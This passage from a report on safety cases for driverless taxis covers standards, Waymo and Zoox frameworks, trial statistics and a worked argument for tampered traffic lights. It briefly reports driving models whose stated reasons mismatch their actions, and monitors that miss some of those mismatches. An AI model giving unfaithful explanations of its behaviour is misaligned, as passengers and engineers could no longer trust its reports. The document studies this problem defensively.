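Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. In Hawkins' example, the top claim is that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use. He first defines "pump", "adequately safe" and "routine use", then makes a subclaim for each known hazard, such as dangerously low blood sugar, and divides each subclaim further until evidence can support it directly. Definitions matter just as much for a taxi, because "the passenger understands the message" is much harder to support if passengers include people who are deaf or don't speak the local language.

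A well-organized argument tree can still rest on poor evidence. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that the notation offers limited guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. Hawkins therefore uses separate arguments for risk, for trust in the evidence and for daily operation. The claim "the passenger hears the message" belongs in the risk argument. "The people in the hearing test resembled real passengers" belongs in the argument for trusting the evidence, and "staff answer the call button within 30 seconds" belongs in the one about operation.

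### What the standards cover

UL 4600 is the best-known standard for the safety case of an autonomous vehicle. UL, which publishes it, says it covers interaction with people who aren't driving. ANSI, the American standards body, lists a human driver's vigilance and ability to accept control as out of scope, although the vehicle's part in a handover is generally in scope. The standard therefore suits a driverless taxi better than a Level 3 car, whose maker could follow it closely and still have no argument that the fallback user will respond.

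The table compares UL 4600 with five other texts. Two of them, AMLAS and SACE, are methods from the University of York. The third column is a judgement about where a message would fit.

| Text | Main subject | Where an explanation or alert fits | Treatment of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | The whole autonomous vehicle | Interaction with passengers and other non-drivers | A general security plan, plus some prompts |
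| ISO/TS 5083 | Design, verification and validation of an ADS | Part of showing that a feature is acceptably safe where it operates | Cyber security is part of monitoring after launch |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Evidence about learned parts, such as the network that reads traffic lights | Not its main subject |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cyber security engineering | Whether an attacker could forge or block an alert | Threat analysis, risk assessment and a cyber security case |
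| AMLAS | One machine-learned component | Requirements, data and tests for the light detector | Not its main subject |
| SACE | An autonomous system in its surroundings | What people need to know when the system leaves its intended conditions | Not its main subject |

*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* recommends using those two standards together. But completing the documents that standards require does not by itself produce a safety argument. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) says that, for automated driving in general, compiling these documents is no longer a sufficient basis for release.

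UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk, so it doesn't settle how good a message has to be. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the standard leaves the meaning of "safe" to whoever creates the safety case. One company might accept a message that 1% of passengers misunderstand, another might accept one that 20% misunderstand, and both could conform if they argued for their choice.

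Confusion and anxiety have even less of a place in the formal safety process. Sirgabsou and colleagues complain that engineers usually deal with them through advice on interface design instead. Their own method rates psychological hazards from A to D by severity, exposure and how hard they are to control. A hazard that causes moderate strain, occurs often and is difficult to control is rated C. The analysis can therefore include explanations even if nobody would be injured without them. The company should still keep claims about psychological hazards separate from claims about injuries. Otherwise, evidence that a message calms people might be used to support a claim that it keeps them in their seats.

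### What developers have published

Waymo has described its method in the most detail. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) makes two subclaims for every criterion: that the criterion is reasonable, and that credible evidence shows the company meets it. If a company applied this method to a message, it would have to justify a target such as "95% of passengers stay seated" before showing that they did. Waymo's template also has columns for each argument's limits and the alternatives its staff rejected. The paper contains no finished safety case, and its introduction describes it as "a methods paper, not a results paper".

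A later Waymo paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), lists twelve criteria for approving a release. One covers cyber security, and another covers improper stops and strandings, with target rates that take duration into account. A third requires monitoring in service, with the option of suspending all or part of it. Waymo includes rider interaction among the operational matters it analyses, but no criterion is specifically about whether riders understand what the car tells them. The paper leaves out the targets. A fleet could also stay comfortably within a target for average strandings for months, and that record would be little guide to an evening when hundreds of cars stop together.

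The framework Zoox published in August 2026 adds up the risks from driving software, the vehicle and operations, and expresses the total as miles per collision, injury or fatality (Zoox, 2026). Zoox clears a safety-relevant change only if this estimate meets the company's target. The estimate includes mistakes by remote staff and faults in their tools, so a misleading screen in the control room should in principle worsen it. Zoox's article on the framework doesn't mention messages to riders or cyber attacks.

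Waymo's 2025 paper calls a fully quantitative total of such different risks "not currently achievable". In Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), Zoox's vice president Qi Hommes said the company does calculate one. A single figure is useful because it forces engineers to compare unlike risks. But to include a confusing message, they would have to estimate how many injuries it causes per mile, and the experiments on passengers provide almost no basis for that estimate.

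The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) notes that Zoox doesn't define how much safer than a human driver its cars must be or publish the figure they currently reach. Its cars have driven about 3 million miles autonomously, too few to show on their own whether they are safer. Even with no deaths in that distance, the 95% upper limit on the death rate would be about one per million miles, compared with roughly one per 80 million in American traffic. Most of the argument about fatalities therefore has to come from simulation and analysis.

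Other public frameworks include Aurora's, which covers both trucks and passenger cars, and *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024), which is based on UL 4600. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) extends the approach to models that combine images, language and driving.

### Alerts that prevent harm and explanations that find faults

A safety case may rely on an alert to prevent harm. For example, if a Level 3 car can't cross a junction, its fallback user has to understand the takeover request and drive. A safety case may also use explanations as evidence about the software. Engineers might read the reasons a driving model gave for thousands of stops and discover that it had stopped twenty times for a parked van.

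*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies user studies as empirical evidence, and evidence that explains a model's behaviour as mechanistic evidence. Kuznietsov and colleagues draw a similar distinction between developers, who can use explanations to find malfunctions, and users, who need them to judge how much to trust the vehicle.

An imperfect explanation tool can be very useful to engineers. The most accurate monitor that Yu and colleagues tested caught 21 of 26 mismatches between a model's text and its path. An engineer can investigate those 21, and other tests may find the remaining five. If a taxi used the same monitor to keep false reasons off the passenger's screen, the passenger would see the five it missed.

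An alert that people's safety depends on needs far stronger proof, because every failure may put someone in danger. Suppose a fleet of Level 3 cars issues 10,000 takeover requests a year and fallback users fail to respond to 8% of them. If the cars can't stop by themselves, all 800 unanswered requests are dangerous. If the cars stop safely in 999 of 1,000 such cases, the expected number of dangerous events is 0.8 a year. Without the automatic stop, keeping dangerous events to one a year would require users to fail only once in 10,000 requests, and demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

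So the easiest way to strengthen the case is often to make it depend less on the person. Improving the response rate from 92% to 96% would halve unanswered requests, but in this example a reliable automatic stop cuts the danger from them a thousandfold.

Engineers also need stronger proof if they treat a lack of bad explanations as evidence of good driving. A wrong reason is worth investigating whatever its source, but the claim "this model stops for the right reasons" needs support from faithfulness tests like those that the driving model ORION failed.

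### A worked fragment for the tampered lights

For the rapidly switching lights at the junction, a fragment of the taxi's safety case could begin with this top claim:

"If someone tampers with the lights in this way, the taxi and its passenger get through the junction without unreasonable risk to anyone."

The company has to define its terms. The junction is in a city with a 50 km/h limit. The attacker has changed only the lights, and another part of the case covers attacks on the taxi itself. The passenger may be blind, deaf or looking at a phone. "Unreasonable" means above the company's stated target for injuries at junctions.

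The argument then follows events in order, from the first strange signal to what the passenger does. The table lists the evidence a company should provide, but nobody has published these results.

| Subclaim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: within four seconds of the first abnormal switch, the taxi stops relying on the lights | 299 independent track trials without a miss; recordings of normal lights to count false alarms | Low sun or a lorry hides the lights; slower switching looks normal; the switching starts too close to the line |
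| Vehicle response: the taxi stops at the line and crosses only with a three-second gap | Simulation of many speeds and distances; track tests; the planner's record of the rule it applied | A wet road lengthens braking; a driver behind expects the taxi to go on green; a building hides cross traffic |
| Message: the passenger receives and understands "The traffic lights aren't working properly. Please stay seated." | The planner's record that the lights caused the stop; sound measurements in the cabin; comprehension tests that include blind and deaf people | The taxi is waiting for another reason; the passenger is asleep; someone has also tampered with the screen |
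| Human action: she stays seated until the taxi drives on or staff tell her to leave | A trial that counts undone belts and opened doors, with and without the message | Participants behaved well because researchers were watching; a real wait lasts longer; a bystander waves her out |

Some defeaters should lead the company to change the taxi rather than the document. If the attacker sets every light to steady green, the taxi may detect nothing abnormal, and the detection subclaim fails. The company could make the taxi check for cross traffic even on green, so that crossing safely depends less on recognising the attack.

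At 50 km/h, the taxi covers 56 metres during the four seconds allowed for detection and another 32 metres while braking at 3 m/s². If it is less than 88 metres from the line when the switching starts, it can't use the full four seconds and still stop gently before the line, so it should brake at the first unexpected red without waiting to work out what is wrong. Within about 14 metres, even hard braking at 7 m/s² won't stop it in time, so the company needs a separate argument about whether to brake anyway or clear the junction.

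Other doubts will remain, such as whether the driver behind will brake. The company can estimate that risk, slow the taxi sooner so that its brake lights come on earlier, and record the remaining risk as accepted, with the name of whoever accepted it.

The message subclaim covers whether the message is true as well as whether the passenger hears it, so the evidence has to cover the whole wait, during which the reason may change. A second safeguard could help with human action. When the passenger reaches for the door, the taxi could say, "Traffic on the right. Keep the door closed." If 10% of passengers reached for the door and this warning stopped four-fifths of them, 2% of all passengers would still open it.

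For a privately owned Level 3 car, the last subclaim could be that either the fallback user takes over while watching the road or the car stays stopped at the line. The company would then have to show that the car won't hand over to someone who presses a pedal without looking up, but it wouldn't have to show that every user responds.

The four steps together are less reliable than each one alone. If each fails independently in 1% of cases, at least one fails in 3.9% of cases. But heavy rain could make several fail together by hiding the lights, lengthening the braking distance and drowning out the loudspeaker.

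### How many trials the claims need

The figure of 299 trials comes from a short calculation. Suppose the detector really misses 1% of tampered lights. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a miss is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, the company needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1.

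It therefore needs 299 trials. If it wants to allow for one miss, it has to decide that beforehand and run more.

| Claimed miss rate | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A detector can be good enough and still fail this test. With a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a miss. A company whose detector fails will be tempted to repeat the series, but even a detector with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 40% chance of completing at least one clean series in ten attempts. The safety case should therefore report every series, including the failures.

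The trials must also be independent. Suppose a company runs ten trials at each of 30 junctions, and the result at a junction is always the same because the view of the lights never changes. The company has 300 results but only 30 independent ones, and 30 results without a miss rule out only miss rates above about 9.5%.

People are harder to test than detectors. Each participant can provide only one first reaction, because anyone who has heard the alert once knows what to expect. Suppose 46 of 50 people (92%) stay seated as instructed. With a sample this small, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing 46 or more stay seated if the true share were 82.6%. The one-sided 95% lower bound is therefore about 83%, which means as many as 17 passengers in 100 might not stay seated.

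A test with 50 people cannot show with 95% confidence that a message works at least 99% of the time. Even if all of them acted correctly, the lower bound on the success rate would be only 94%. The company would need to test 299 people without a failure, but the simulator and road experiments with staged attacks typically had between 20 and 50 participants.

Both figures also apply only to people and conditions like those in the test. The miss rate does not measure false alarms, so a detector that always raised an alarm would pass all 299 trials.

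### Joining the safety and security arguments

An attacker chooses when to attack. Suppose the detector always fails if the switching starts while the taxi is in a certain two-metre stretch of a 400-metre approach, perhaps because the software changes cameras there. A trial with a random starting point has a 0.5% chance of landing in that stretch, so there is a 22% chance that all 299 trials would start outside it. The company could then correctly report a miss rate below 1% for random faults, even though an attacker who knew about the stretch would succeed every time.

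Tests against an attacker should search for the worst case instead of sampling typical ones. Two hundred trials, one every two metres, would certainly include the weak stretch. To find weaknesses in the passenger message, testers would try contradictory instructions on the screen, a bystander pretending to be staff, and attacks timed for the moment the taxi stops.

It is also hard to estimate how often attacks will happen. Waymo's cyber security criterion combines how feasible an attack is with how serious its consequences would be, and considers the probability of an attempt only if information is available. That seems right, because the safety case can then claim that the passenger remains safe if someone tampers with the lights, without having to estimate how often that will happen. A measure such as Zoox's miles per event is less suited to attacks, because one attack could affect every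 car in the fleet at once, even after millions of miles without an event.

The two arguments also have to share their assumptions. Suppose the screen and the loudspeaker each fail once in 1,000 stops. If their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million stops. But if the same computer controls both, an attacker who takes it over can disable both at once. The safety engineer's calculation is correct for random faults but doesn't apply to that attack.

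Security measures can also create hazards. For example, a taxi that cuts an outside connection may also cut off the passenger's call line. A joint case should therefore include a security subclaim for every alert that people depend on, and a safety subclaim for every response to an attack. ISO/SAE 21434 helps because its risk assessment covers harm to people as well as financial, operational and privacy damage. Separate teams can write the safety and security arguments, as long as someone is responsible for checking each against the other.

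### When field data or an update reopens the case

UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, which compare a measurement with a threshold and connect the result to a claim. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that companies need early signs of trouble as well as indicators of past harm, such as crashes.

For the taxi, an early sign might be the share of passengers who open the door during an unexpected stop. Suppose the case claims that no more than 1% do. In 1,000 stops, the company would expect at most ten opened doors. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of counting 20 or more would be less than one in 200. So if the company counted 20, it should treat the claim as defeated until it finds out why, even if nobody was hurt.

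Field monitoring can provide far more first reactions than a laboratory. Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes during the San Francisco blackout. If a passenger was aboard for one stop in five, that evening alone could have produced over 300 observations of what people do when a taxi doesn't move, though these observations would not be independent.

One event can be enough to reopen a claim. After a Zoox car drove into an active fire scene, the company first added measures to keep its cars away from such scenes. According to the recall report published by NHTSA (2026), Zoox's safety committee decided on a recall on 7 July, although the company had found only one event of this kind. NHTSA's updated version of the report dates the new software to 15 July. A single event can show that the software can't do something the safety case relies on, even though it may hardly change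 an average risk figure over millions of miles.

After a security update, some of the old evidence may no longer apply. A patch to the display software may invalidate the tests of the message but not the braking tests. After an update to the light detector, its 299 earlier trials apply to software that is no longer in the car. The company might rerun all of them, or argue that the change couldn't have affected the result and support that argument with a smaller set of tests. It can make that argument only if it has recorded which component each piece of evidence concerns.

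A newly discovered vulnerability can invalidate a claim even if the vehicle hasn't changed. If researchers find a way to control the loudspeaker from the entertainment system, the evidence that passengers obey spoken instructions then shows how much harm an attacker could do. The company may have to restrict the service before a patch is ready. A rushed patch can introduce a fault, so the safety case should specify in advance the minimum tests for an emergency update.

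### Confirmation bias and confidentiality

The best-known criticism of safety cases is that people who set out to show that a system is safe will find evidence that it is. Hawkins attributes this objection to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, along with the complaints that companies write safety cases after the design is finished and treat them as paperwork. A company testing its stop message could easily collect only favorable evidence by asking passengers whether they understood the message without counting how many opened the door.

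The loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 is the standard example of a poor safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". But he also concluded that a properly prepared one would have prevented the loss, so his report is a reason to prepare safety cases well rather than abandon them.

Hawkins proposes looking for challenges after each step of the argument, before building the next, and then getting an independent review. Waymo's precautions include the column for rejected alternatives, a separate team of writers, and a further reviewer who checks for bias but also works for Waymo. These measures are sensible, but there is little evidence so far of how well they work. Hawkins illustrates his method with a simplified pump, and the usefulness of a column for counter-arguments depends on the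 quality of the ones people enter.

Leveson's critics have replied that she hasn't shown safety cases to be ineffective. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, accepts her reminders of their limits but argues that published data, for example from the North Sea, don't support her stronger claim. His review concerns offshore oil and gas, where regulators have long experience of safety cases, so it is weaker evidence about software that changes every few weeks.

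Confidentiality is harder to defend. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the standard doesn't require a developer to show the technical content of its safety case to the public or any third party. The assessment report describes how far the developer conforms without revealing the case. A passenger could therefore learn that a taxi company conforms without learning whether anyone tested the vehicle's messages on people like her.

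Companies can reply that full disclosure would help attackers and competitors, and that publishing the method is better than publishing nothing. On the second point, Axios fairly argues that Zoox's framework gives regulators and academics something specific to examine, though it notes that the framework isn't an independent certification. Regulators can also see confidential material, and the draft UN rules let them ask for audits or more tests, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley.

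A company could still publish the test results for its messages, including how many people it tested, who they were, what they did and which doubts it accepted. For example, "46 of 50 stayed seated, and none of the 50 was blind" would not help an attacker, but a blind passenger would want to know it before booking.
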